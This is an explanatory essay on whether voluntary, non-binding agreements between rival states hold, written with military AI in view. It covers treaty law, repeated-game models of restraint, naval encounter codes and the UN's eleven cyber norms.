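# Whether voluntary norms between rival states last, and what that means for AI development

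## What a non-binding norm is, and what it means for one to last

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that humans must take part in military decisions made with artificial intelligence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). On the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint text, in which they said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026).

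Neither promise is legally binding. Governments make many promises like these, with rivals as well as friends, on subjects from aircraft de-icing to nuclear weapons. No court can hear a complaint if a government breaks one, and either side may withdraw at any time. Some have still lasted for decades, while others failed quickly.

A norm is a shared standard of how states ought to behave. Some norms are also law, such as the ban on seizing a neighbour's territory by force. A non-binding (or voluntary) norm is one that states accept politically, without a legal duty to keep it. For example, many wealthy states have accepted since the 1970s that they should spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but a government that spends less breaks no law.

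The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law. Because international law governs the agreement, a state that breaks it owes reparation to the injured party, which may also take countermeasures, meaning acts that would be unlawful if the other side had not broken the rules first.

A political commitment is a promise between governments. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, a 2023 paper by the American law professors Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, defines it as an agreement that international law does not govern, so nobody has a legal duty to comply and a breach has no legal consequences. An older name was "gentlemen's agreement". A norm is the standard that particular governments take on when they make such a commitment.

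In practice, it can be hard to tell a treaty from a political commitment. Many agreements do not specify their legal status, and lawyers disagree about whether to go by what the parties intended or by the text and its context. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, while Iran insisted that it was binding. The wording of an agreement is not a reliable guide either. An official at the US Federal Trade Commission described State Department review of a draft to Bradley and colleagues as a quick exchange of emails, in which the reply might be to change "shall" to "intend to". The State Department warns drafters to avoid both "will" and "shall", yet of the formal non-binding agreements that Bradley and colleagues collected, 69% contained "will" and 45% contained "shall".

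### Form, substance and monitoring

Promises between states vary in more than whether they are law. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes three dimensions. Obligation is how firmly the parties commit themselves. Precision is how exactly the rules spell out what the parties must do. Delegation is how far the parties let a third party, such as a court, interpret and apply the rules. Hard law scores high on all three. Soft law is weaker on at least one, and the paper argues that states often prefer it because it is easier to reach, intrudes less on sovereignty, and leaves room for compromise and for uncertainty about the future.

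Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates an agreement's legal form from its substance (how much change it demands) and its structure (what the parties set up to monitor each other and deal with breaches). Substance and structure come in degrees, but in his view a text is either legally binding or it isn't, and "soft law" is an analyst's label that negotiators rarely if ever use. This contradicts Abbott and Snidal, who hold that obligation can be more or less stringent. Raustiala's separation is more useful for studying voluntary norms because it keeps us from blaming legal form for a weakness in substance or structure.

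A treaty can be vague, for instance. Under Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every party has a legal duty to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The article contains no number of warheads and no deadline firmer than "an early date", and it names nobody to judge whether a party's faith is good. A pledge, on the other hand, can be exact. The agreement that the United States made with the Taliban in February 2020 was non-binding, as Bradley and colleagues classify it, and it called for all US forces to leave Afghanistan by the end of 1 May 2021. Anyone who could count soldiers could check it. (It is an odd member of the class, since Washington did not recognise the Taliban as a state.)

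Monitoring also does not depend on legal form, since a government can accept inspectors without accepting a legal duty. When Bradley and colleagues searched their formal non-binding agreements for typical phrases, they found provisions on inspections in 20% and references to settling disputes in 24%. Many of those inspections are presumably of factories and laboratories rather than missile silos.

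Calling a norm "voluntary" means only that states have no legal duty to follow it. Critics who expect such a norm to fail because it is vague, or because nobody can check compliance, are objecting to its substance or monitoring. The same objection would apply to a treaty with the same wording and no inspectors.

### How common the form is

Before Bradley and colleagues, nobody had counted US non-binding agreements, largely because no central office collected them. One of the two databases they built holds more than 800 joint statements and communiqués, which governments issue after high-level meetings. They found these mostly in presidential papers and State Department releases, and kept the task manageable by taking only documents with "statement" or "communique" in the title.

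The other database holds more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements. These typically look like treaties, with numbered articles, start dates and exit clauses, but the parties do not intend them to have legal force. To find them, the three professors looked at 82 agencies and offices, 11 of which had substantial collections online. They also sent 23 requests under the Freedom of Information Act and sued the Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security, which had been among the least responsive. The Defense Department identified six thousand documents that might fall under the request and had handed over several hundred by the time the article went to press.

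For 1989 to 2016, these numbers can be compared with the full list of binding agreements that the State Department reported to Congress. By the end of that period, non-binding agreements were beginning to outnumber binding ones, even though the non-binding ones were plainly undercounted. This was partly because presidents were concluding fewer binding agreements. Bill Clinton signed an average of 257 executive agreements a year (binding agreements that a president makes without the Senate's treaty procedure), and Barack Obama signed 148. The trend extends beyond the United States. A Mexican respondent to the survey reported that 70% of the agreements now reaching the foreign ministry for review are non-binding, although a Dutch official had noticed no increase.

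These figures are certainly too low. The rise they show is also less certain than it looks, because older paper records are harder to find, so a database built this way will tend to show growth whether or not there was any. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rely on interviews, in which nearly every official reported the same rise. But it would be a mistake to read the count as evidence about rivals.

 

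Of the formal agreements, 57% concern regulatory cooperation and 53% concern the exchange of information, with many covering both. Bradley and colleagues point out that in many such cases, neither side makes a large investment that it would lose if the other stopped performing. If one agency stops cooperating, its partner stops too. The databases also leave out oral understandings with no joint text, so the Shenzhen agreement on military AI would not appear in them. Governments evidently trust non-binding agreements for ordinary business, but that doesn't show whether such agreements can restrain an adversary.

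### What counts as lasting

A promise that either side may revoke at will can still stay in effect after the people who made it have left office. William Howard Taft, as secretary of war under Theodore Roosevelt, described an arrangement over jurisdiction at the two ends of the Panama Canal as "revocable at will", but later administrations kept observing it. Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, similarly told the Senate that the notes he had exchanged in 1917 with Japan, then a rival for influence in China, were a declaration of policy, good for as long as the president and the State Department wanted to continue it. Washington and Tokyo cancelled those notes in 1923. Both promises were equally easy to revoke, so that cannot explain why one lasted longer.

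Durability is how long a norm lasts under pressure. Judging it requires asking whether states still affirm the text, still act in line with it, and still use it to accuse others and excuse themselves. A norm can meet some of these tests and fail others at the same time.

In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States pledged to China that it would gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. Ten years later George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, and said when announcing it that the US commitment to its communiqués with China had not changed. China protested that the sale violated the 1982 communiqué, and has said the same of later sales. The United States has answered that the pledge always depended on China's peaceful intentions towards Taiwan. Asking only whether the communiqué "survived" would miss most of this, because the text remained in place and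 both governments kept arguing in its terms, even though on most readings US conduct did not match it.

The nuclear deal with Iran broke down in a different order, with one party withdrawing its support before the other began to breach the terms. The United States abandoned the deal in May 2018, but Iran stayed within the main limits on its enriched uranium for about another year. When Iran began to exceed them in 2019, it justified this by citing paragraphs of the deal that, on its reading, allowed it to stop performing once the other side had stopped.

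Accusations and excuses help show whether a norm still holds, even though they are easy to make. Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie gave the best-known explanation in a 1986 article on the study of international organisation. A norm is a claim about what ought to happen, so a single violation does not refute it. Their example was that people driving drunk does not prove there is no rule against it. An observer learns more from how the offender explains the act and how others respond. A government that hides what it did, or claims an exception, still treats the norm as something it has to take into account.

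Taken too far, this argument implies that a norm can never end, because no breach would count as evidence against it. A workable version needs a test for when a norm has ended, and the obvious one is that states break it openly, offer no excuse, and hear no complaint from anyone else. One such episode might be a lapse, but a run of them would mean that the norm had ended, even if diplomats still recited the text every year. A norm can also remain useful in propaganda long after it has stopped restraining anybody, so accusations and excuses cannot replace evidence about conduct.

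In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), Jeffrey Legro measured the strength of a norm without looking at whether states obeyed it, since otherwise "strong norms produce obedience" would be true by definition. He used three measures: specificity (how clearly the rules set out what they permit and forbid), durability (how long the rules have been in force and how well they have withstood challenges) and concordance (how widely states endorse them in diplomacy and treaties). He applied these to restraints on submarine attacks, the bombing of civilians and chemical weapons in the Second World War. The strength of a norm was a poor predictor of what states did, and each military's established ways of fighting were a better one.

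Legro's durability is narrower than the sense defined above because he deliberately excluded conduct from it. His other measures are still useful. Concordance roughly measures whether states affirm the text. Specificity has to be established before conduct can be judged, since nobody can tell whether a government is keeping to a standard without knowing what it requires. For the same reason, a vague norm may last indefinitely, but only on paper. His result is also a reason not to infer restraint from diplomatic support, however wide.

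### Keeping a promise and being changed by it

Compliance is conduct that matches a norm, whether or not the norm caused it. A norm's effect is the difference it makes to conduct. The most obvious case of compliance without effect is when a government promises to do what it had already decided to do. Raustiala writes that some agreements "simply ratify the status quo ante".

In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a treaty under which each would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. A White House fact sheet quoted by Raustiala described the treaty as codifying reductions that both presidents had already announced. Bradley and colleagues recount that George W. Bush first proposed a non-binding agreement, but Putin insisted on a binding one, partly to secure the American commitment. The United States reached the ceiling well before the deadline.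 Because it never wished to break its promise, its compliance is weak evidence that the treaty restrained it. Perhaps the treaty would have made it harder to back out, but the United States never tried to, so this effect was not tested.

The withdrawal from Afghanistan shows that a promise can have an effect even when a government keeps it late. US forces stayed past the agreed deadline of 1 May 2021, and Joe Biden's administration aimed to leave by 31 August instead. Biden said afterwards that if the United States had missed that date too, the Taliban would probably have attacked its troops. If he was right, the agreement still shaped American conduct, though much of its effect must have come from the threat of attack. Claims about effect always depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. That guess is safest when a government had a clear reason to break its promise and kept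 it anyway.

Neither side gains by cheating on an agreement about de-icing aircraft, and Bradley and colleagues think that a non-binding agreement offers enough assurance when interests converge like this. Rivals who promise each other restraint are in a harder position. Each would most like the other to hold back while it remains free to act. Its second choice is mutual restraint, its third is no restraint on either side, and its last is to hold back alone. If they deal with each other only once, each government does better by breaking the promise whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both keep it than that both break it. A treaty would not remove the temptation, since compliance with treaties also often rests on self-interest, reciprocity and reputation.

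## Why rivals keep promises that no court enforces

Rival governments usually deal with each other repeatedly. Their navies meet in the same straits every year, and a government that breaks a promise will probably want something from the other side within months. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) gives the example of spy satellites. Each side can leave the other's satellites alone because it expects to lose its own if it starts shooting. Fearon was summarising what political scientists call cooperation theory, which developed in the 1980s largely around one simple model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

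The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which police question two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Rivals who promise each other restraint face the same temptation, but they face it repeatedly.

### When restraint pays

Suppose two states have each promised to hold back from something, and each decides every round (say, a year) whether to keep its promise. Let T be what a state gains in a round when it alone breaks its promise, R what it gains when both keep their promises, and P what it gains when both break them. T is larger than R, which is larger than P. The state that keeps its promise while the other cheats gets a fourth payoff, but this doesn't affect the cheat's decision because the cheat never receives it.

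A state cares less about the next round than about this one, because it is impatient or because there may not be a next round. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives the next round. A gain of 3 in the next round is then worth 3d now, and a gain of 3 in the round after that is worth 3d². Let k be the detection lag, the number of rounds a breach stays unseen. Once the other side discovers a breach, it never cooperates again, which game theorists call a grim strategy.

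A state that always keeps its promise gets R in every round, which is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

The sum has this short form because multiplying 1 + d + d² + … by d removes only the first term. If X is the sum, then X = 1 + dX, so X = 1 / (1 − d).

A state that breaks its promise gets T for k rounds and P in every round after that. The P rounds start k rounds from now, so they are worth d^k × P / (1 − d). The T rounds are an endless run of T with everything from that point on cut off, which leaves T(1 − d^k) / (1 − d). Restraint therefore pays when

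R / (1 − d) ≥ [T(1 − d^k) + P d^k] / (1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − d^k(T − P). Moving the terms around gives the condition:

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The fraction divides what a state gains in each round of undetected cheating by how far its payoff drops once the other side finds out.

In these examples, R is 3 and P is 1. If T is 5 and the other side learns of a breach after one round, the fraction is 2/4, so d must be at least 0.50. At that value, keeping the promise is worth 3 / 0.5 = 6, and breaking it is also worth 6, with 5 now and a total of 1 from all later rounds. The table repeats the calculation for a larger prize and a slower discovery. In the last column, d is purely the chance of another round, and is converted into the number of rounds the state would have to expect on average, counting the present one.

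| Gain from breaking alone (T) | Detection lag in rounds (k) | Lowest d at which restraint pays | Rounds the state must expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.84 | about 6 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.89 | about 9 or 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.97 | about 36 |

A larger prize increases the gain from cheating in each round before discovery, and a longer lag before discovery gives the cheat more of those rounds and delays the punishment. Here, letting a breach go unseen for four rounds instead of one does almost as much harm as quadrupling the prize. Governments usually have little control over the prize, but they can often shorten the lag.

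The threshold also depends on P. A state that expects to do well in open competition has less to fear from the end of cooperation. If P were 2.5 instead of 1, the threshold in the first row would rise from 0.50 to 0.80, and if P were as high as R, no threat to stop cooperating would work.

Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but not certain. If each side expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, however much they care about the future. Restraint also fails if both sides know in advance which round will be the last. Neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

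### What the model leaves out

Real governments misread each other. Suppose neither side ever cheats, but each year there is a 5% chance that one wrongly concludes the other has. Under a grim strategy, which ends cooperation permanently after one perceived violation, the chance that cooperation survives ten years is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A state can guard against this by punishing for a limited time and then returning to cooperation, but a shorter punishment deters less, so both strategies are risky when the evidence is poor.

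Promises are harder to enforce when more states are involved. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, repeats an argument from the cooperation theorists that as the number of states grows, so does the chance that one of them is too weak or too confused to spot a breach and respond to it. And if the only available punishment is to stop cooperating with everyone, it also hurts the states that kept their promises.

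The model also treats a state as a single person with fixed tastes. Koremenos compares a government's promise to a resolution, made right after a feast, to eat no chocolate cake tomorrow. The resolution is sincere, but the cake is more tempting the next day. Elections and changes in a leader's coalition shift foreign policy in a similar way, because an incoming government may value both the prize and the future differently from the one that made the promise. The model also leaves out the possibility that winning a prize ends the game, so that the winner has no later rounds to fear. Some people expect a decisive lead in AI to be such a prize.

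Fearon adds that states have to agree on terms before they can keep them, and that there are nearly always several deals that both would prefer to none but rank differently. A government that expects a deal to last thirty years has more reason to hold out for better terms than one that expects it to collapse in two. The patience that makes a promise enforceable can therefore also delay agreement, and Fearon thinks this may explain the early arms competition of the Cold War better than the fear of cheating does.

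If he is right, the lack of an agreement between rivals is weak evidence that neither would keep one. His argument may also help explain why rivals reach voluntary norms at all. When either side can walk away, both have less reason to fight over the terms, but the agreement is also worth less to them.

### Rules that nobody gains by breaking

When neither side gains by cheating, as with the de-icing of aircraft, states don't need to be threatened to keep a promise. Many such cases are coordination problems, in which the parties need a common rule, such as which side of the road to drive on, and follow it once they know what it is. They may fight over which rule to adopt but still have no reason to break it afterwards. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, give the example of choosing a host city for the Olympic Games. Several governments want the Games badly, but once the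 International Olympic Committee has picked a city, the losers do not stage rival Games.

In April 2014, naval chiefs from around the Pacific met in Qingdao and approved the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The American, Chinese and Japanese navies all accepted it. The code is voluntary, and much of it deals with coordination. It gives warships that meet by chance shared signals and radio phrases, so that captains can tell each other which way they are about to turn. Captains have a reason to use these signals because none of them gains from a collision. US commanders have repeatedly described most of their meetings with Chinese warships as safe and professional.

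The code also lists things a prudent commander avoids, such as pointing guns, lasers or fire-control radar (the kind that aims weapons) at another ship. A navy can gain by breaking this part of the code, because frightening a visitor may persuade it to stay away. The best-known complaints are about these acts. In February 2020 the US Pacific Fleet accused a Chinese destroyer of violating the code by shining a laser at an American patrol aircraft west of Guam. China's defence ministry disputed the account and blamed the aircraft for circling low over Chinese ships. In December 2018 Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of locking fire-control radar onto a Japanese plane. South Korea denied it and complained that the plane had flown dangerously close. In 2024 the two governments agreed on steps to prevent a repeat, based on the code, but did not settle who had been right in 2018.

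Close passes have also continued. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* near a reef in the Spratly Islands. Washington called the manoeuvre unsafe and unprofessional, while Beijing said the American ship should not have been there.

Slow detection cannot explain these episodes, because the crews saw what was happening (though they disagreed about the radar). They had no useful way to punish it. A navy that responded by ignoring the code would endanger its own sailors, so it complains and keeps using the signals. The code works best when both sides want the same thing, and it has done less to stop a government that wants to push another's ships out of waters it claims. It also does not cover coast guards and fishing fleets, which do much of the pushing.

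### Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation

The only threat in the model is that if one side stops cooperating, the other will too. Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, added two other forces, and *International Common Law* (Guzman and Meyer 2009) calls all three the "Three Rs of Compliance". Reciprocity means no longer keeping one's own side of the agreement. Retaliation means doing the offender further harm, even though this also hurts the state that retaliates. Reputation is what other governments conclude about whether the offender will keep its next promise.

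Reciprocity has a good record in the right conditions. Canada and the United States have shared their boundary waters under a treaty of 1909, and Guzman and Meyer attribute its success to each side knowing that if it stopped complying, the other would too. The threat to stop complying in return fails when it wouldn't hurt the offender. If a government tortures its prisoners, other governments are unlikely to torture theirs in reply, and the offender wouldn't care if they did. The threat also fails if one side's interests change so much that it would now rather have no agreement. Reciprocity doesn't require a treaty, however, and works as well for informal agreements.

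We can add retaliation to the model by lowering P for the cheat. Suppose sanctions reduce its payoff by 2 in every round after discovery, so that P falls from 1 to −1. With T at 20, the threshold drops from 0.89 to 0.81 if the breach is discovered after one round, but only from 0.97 to 0.95 if discovery takes four, so late punishment is a much weaker deterrent. Punishment also hurts the state that imposes it, which may decide when the time comes that it isn't worth it. Where many states have suffered, each would like another to go first.

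Other states can punish a broken promise through reputation without any sacrifice, since each only has to revise its opinion of the state that broke it. A government known to keep inconvenient promises can ask for more in return for the next one. But outsiders often cannot tell who broke which promise, and without a neutral judge the injured side has trouble proving it. Lawyers also disagree about whether a state has one reputation or several. If it has several, cheating on fisheries might have little effect on whether others trust it on missiles. They disagree too about whether a bad reputation belongs to the country or only to the government of the day. Guzman and Meyer think that a state risks less of its reputation on a voluntary promise than on a treaty. Rivals may have little reputation to lose with each other in any case, since a government that already expects to be cheated has little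 trust to withdraw. Reputation then has to work mainly through how third countries respond.

### Why governments choose the weaker form

It is odd that governments choose non-binding agreements if treaties put more pressure on them to comply. Two companies that spend months negotiating a supply contract don't usually then declare it unenforceable. Guzman (2003) points out in *The Design of International Agreements* that states have few ways to make a promise credible, including binding form, monitoring and compulsory dispute settlement, and routinely decline to use them.

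In the classic paper *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) argues that a treaty makes a promise more credible by publicly staking the nation's reputation on it, but that governments sometimes want the promise without the publicity. An informal agreement can be quick and secret, it can avoid a ratification fight, and the parties can change or drop it later. In 1962, to help end the Cuban missile crisis, the Kennedy administration privately assured Moscow that American missiles would leave Turkey. A treaty would have taken months and required Kennedy to defend the concession in the Senate.

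Guzman and Meyer accept part of this and doubt the rest. Many governments face little legislative check on treaties, and authoritarian ones face none, so avoiding ratification can't be the general explanation. It may still explain a deal between Washington and Beijing, since one reluctant legislature is enough to block a treaty. They also doubt that informal texts are easier to amend by agreement. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports, needs every member's assent to change its voluntary guidelines, just as changing a treaty might. Flexibility adds a risk as well as removing one, because a promise that is easy for one side to escape is easy for the other side too.

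They offer four explanations of their own. The simplest is that in coordination problems, where nobody will want to cheat, the parties choose whichever form of agreement involves less paperwork.

Another explanation, called "loss avoidance", builds on Guzman's earlier article. When a company breaks a contract, a court makes it pay damages to the other company. When a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation and perhaps suffers sanctions, but its partner does not gain what it loses, so the penalty is a net loss for the two states together. As an invented example, suppose a breach causes them a combined loss of 10, and breaking a treaty causes the offender a further reputational loss of 4. If a voluntary promise has a 30% chance of failing, the expected loss is 3. If a treaty cuts that chance to 20%, the expected loss is 20% of 14, or 2.8, and the treaty is slightly better. If it cuts the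 chance only to 25%, the expected loss is 3.5, and the two states should choose the voluntary promise. On this account, governments choose voluntary promises when they think a treaty would not prevent many more breaches.

Guzman and Meyer's "delegation" theory is about how states change the rules. A state may break a rule in the hope that nobody notices, or break it openly in the hope that everyone will follow. Both are easier when the rule isn't legally binding. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a deal on civilian nuclear trade with India, which the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group plainly ruled out. Several members objected, but in September 2008 the group gave way and made an exception. Guzman and Meyer see this as a leading state updating a rule efficiently. A rival could fairly describe it as a powerful government breaking a rule until the others changed it. Adversaries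 have good reason to suspect this sort of leadership, even if partners who broadly share a goal may welcome it.

Guzman and Meyer's remaining explanation concerns what they call international common law, meaning the opinions of courts and expert bodies. These opinions bind few states or none, but they influence how all states read a treaty. The explanation applies least to promises between rivals, who seldom let an outside body interpret their agreements.

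Guzman and Meyer assume throughout that, other things being equal, voluntary promises hold somewhat less well than treaties.

### The objection from easy promises

By the 1990s several scholars had noticed that states comply with most of their treaties although hardly anyone enforces them. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, the best known of this "managerial" school, concluded that breaches are mostly unintended and happen because treaties are unclear, poor states lack the means to carry them out, or circumstances change. They recommended responding with help, discussion and openness, and with little punishment.

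In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) dispute the idea that states need no enforcement because they mostly keep unenforced promises. They argue that states that cannot enforce a promise will choose one they would mostly have kept anyway, so their good record doesn't show whether harder promises would hold. They compare this inference to that of a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She doesn't consider that an orchestra with less rehearsal time will play easier music.

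Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far an agreement moves states from what they would have done without it. To show why depth needs enforcement, they model two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and value each round 95% as much as the one before. Two rounds of punishment are enough to protect an agreement to cut tariffs by 5%. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the deal. Even if the punishment never ends, the two countries can sustain a cut of at most about 37%.

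Downs and colleagues' survey of arms agreements since 1945 fits the pattern for most of the Cold War. The SALT II agreement of 1979, which Washington and Moscow both observed for several years without ratifying it, limited launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The naval treaty the great powers signed in Washington in the early 1920s required much more, and states cheated on it. Japan's *Yamato* was 95% heavier than announced. Downs and colleagues also cite work suggesting that the Montreal Protocol, the much-praised treaty on ozone-damaging gases, largely formalized cuts that producers were already prepared to make.

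States may promise only what is easy, which is a serious problem for anyone who defends voluntary norms by citing compliance rates. The managerial reply that most breaches are innocent does not solve it, because if states make only easy promises, the breaches that remain may well be mostly accidents.

The managerial school has a stronger case on openness. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships widely ignored them. The rules then required separate ballast tanks, and compliance became nearly perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Managerialists credit transparency, since a tank is easier for an inspector in port to see than oil discharged at sea at night. Downs and colleagues credit the power to detain ships, since detention cost about $20,000 a day. Both explanations seem right. In the model, the change shortened the detection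 lag and lowered the cheat's payoff after discovery, but the case does not show which effect mattered more.

Koremenos suggests that enforcement may exist without appearing in the text. In her random sample of 234 registered agreements, 33% contain provisions for punishment. She used each agreement's features to predict whether it should have them, and found 14 that unexpectedly did not. She argues that the parties to these agreements may have left punishment implicit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, has no punishment clause, but a state that breaks it can still expect consequences. This makes a missing clause weaker evidence that the promise was an easy one. But the finding is limited evidence about rivals, because half of the 14 cases are human rights agreements and only one is in her security category. A clause may also be missing because nobody intended to punish violations.

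Downs and colleagues concede that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War had little formal enforcement but made deep cuts, about 30% in strategic delivery vehicles and 40% in warheads under START. They hesitate to count these treaties as exceptions because the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody can say what it would have built without them. They also accept that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A promise that is too demanding today may become easy to keep if the thing it forbids loses its value.

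A promise that changes little can still be useful if each side was unsure what the other meant to do. Two governments that both intend to hold back may arm against each other because neither knows the other's intentions. A promise that is easy to keep, and that each can check, may prevent this. It works only when their intentions are compatible, and it gives no protection against a government that has decided to cheat.

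### Binding and non-binding agreements compared

The ideal experiment would make the same promise between the same states binding in half the cases, but nobody can run it. Governments choose a binding or voluntary form to suit each promise, so a simple comparison of compliance rates has the same flaw as the comparison of the two orchestras.

*Commitment and Compliance* (Shelton, 2000) collects case studies of non-binding norms on the environment, trade and finance, human rights and arms control. Compliance varied widely, and legal form was only one of the things that seemed to affect it. The studies also found that non-binding norms usually prepare the way for a treaty or fill in the details of one, so it is hard to tell how much the voluntary text itself changes what states do. The book covers instruments that had attracted attention, and its contributors did not use a common measure of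 success, so it is better evidence of how voluntary norms can work than of how often they do.

*The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998) comes closer to comparing binding and voluntary commitments directly. Its case studies found high compliance with binding agreements, partly because governments had been careful to promise only what they knew they could deliver. Voluntary declarations were often more ambitious, and some changed behaviour more. In 1987, ministers from the countries around the North Sea declared that they would roughly halve the nutrients and dangerous substances entering it between 1985 and 1995. Most countries met the target for phosphorus but missed it for nitrogen. Compliance was mixed, but the declaration changed what governments did more than a modest treaty that everyone kept.

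This supports the view, shared by Guzman, Meyer and Raustiala, that a government can seek more ambitious commitments in exchange for accepting a non-binding agreement. It also complicates the objection about easy promises, since states may comply less with a voluntary norm than with a treaty because the norm requires more of them. But the North Sea states were mostly wealthy democracies that wanted cleaner water and met regularly to review their progress, and none feared that a neighbour would gain a military advantage by secretly polluting. European Community law later made some of the same measures compulsory for most of them.

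The largest body of evidence covers only treaties. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral, Van Katwyk and colleagues gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 they judged to be of higher quality. Treaties on trade and finance generally worked, but those in other fields, including human rights, the environment and security, mostly did not. The underlying studies are largely observational, and pooling them puts outcomes as different as tariffs and torture on one scale. Hoffman and colleagues also did not compare treaties with voluntary agreements, so their results can't show whether voluntary agreements would have done better or worse.

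Still, their findings suggest that making a treaty binding is not enough to make it effective. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed promise of making treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Security treaties seldom have them. Koremenos found provisions for punishment in only 8 of the 47 security agreements in her sample.

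## How rivals agreed on eleven UN cyber norms and kept the text alive

The eleven UN norms on how states should behave in cyberspace come with no penalties or inspectors. Twenty governments agreed on them in 2015, including the United States, China and Russia, whose hackers were working against each other at the time. The same governments have repeatedly endorsed the list since. These endorsements don't show whether their hackers behaved any differently, but they still need explaining, because the governments have disagreed about the purpose of the norms from the start.

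### From a Russian letter to an agreed list

In September 1998 Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, warned the UN secretary-general in a letter that information weapons could set off a new arms race. That December the General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution without a vote. The resolution mainly asked governments for their views, but it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda, where it has stayed. American officials suspected Moscow of wanting a treaty that would hold back the side with better computers and help governments censor the internet.

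The UN often gives such a subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small group of people named by governments, which issues a report only if all its members agree. The first GGE on cyber security had fifteen members and met in 2004 and 2005. It produced no report because the members could not agree on how to describe military uses of the technology, or on whether to cover online content as well as the networks that carry it. From 2005 to 2008, the United States cast the only vote against Russia's yearly resolution.

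Barack Obama's administration was more willing to negotiate. A new group of fifteen agreed on a short report in 2010, but it settled little except that states should keep discussing norms. The group that reported in 2013 went further and agreed that both international law, in particular the UN Charter, and state sovereignty apply to what states do in cyberspace. Western governments had pressed to include international law, and Russia and China to include sovereignty, so each side got wording it wanted.

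In 2015 a group of twenty experts added the eleven norms. The General Assembly then called on every member state to be guided by the group's report, again without a vote, which gave the norms the formal support of the whole UN.

### What the norms ask for

The UN's term for computers and networks is information and communications technologies, or ICTs. Each norm in the 2015 report has a letter, which diplomats still use. In plain words, states should:

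- (a) work together to make the use of ICTs more stable and secure, and to prevent practices that they accept are harmful;
- (b) look at all the relevant information after an incident, including its context, its consequences and the difficulty of establishing who was responsible;
- (c) not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts with ICTs;
- (d) consider how best to share information, help each other and prosecute terrorists and criminals who use ICTs;
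- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
- (f) not damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, or knowingly support others who do;
- (g) protect their own critical infrastructure;
- (h) respond when another state asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure, or asks them to stop one that comes from their territory;
- (i) take reasonable steps to keep supply chains secure, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions;
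- (j) encourage people to report security flaws responsibly, and share the known remedies;
- (k) not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, and not use their own teams for attacks.

Under most of these norms, a government should protect its own networks or help others protect theirs, and few governments object to that in principle. Only (c), (f) and (k) contain the words "should not", and these are the ones that would restrain a rival.

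Norm (f) is narrower than the summary suggests. Read downwards, the left-hand column of the table gives its exact wording.

| Words of norm (f) | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| "A State should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity" | How much a government must know, and whether tolerating a criminal gang counts as support |
| "contrary to its obligations under international law" | Which operations are unlawful in the first place, since governments disagree about this |
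| "that intentionally damages critical infrastructure" | Whether erasing data is damage, and whether a government answers for damage that spreads further than it intended |
| "or otherwise impairs the use and operation of critical infrastructure" | How serious an interruption has to be, and whether hiding in a network for later use counts |
| "to provide services to the public" | Which services count, since each state decides for itself what infrastructure is critical |

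The words about international law narrow norm (f) the most. Read strictly, the norm adds nothing, because it covers only operations that the law already forbids. The European Union offered a more generous reading in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript. The EU said that the law forbids coercive interference in other states' affairs in general terms, and that the norms make clear that disrupting critical infrastructure with ransomware is prohibited. On this view, the norm specifies where a general rule applies, which is useful when governments dispute its reach. Ukraine omitted the legal qualification when it described the norm at the same meeting and accused Russia of attacking its energy and telecommunications networks.

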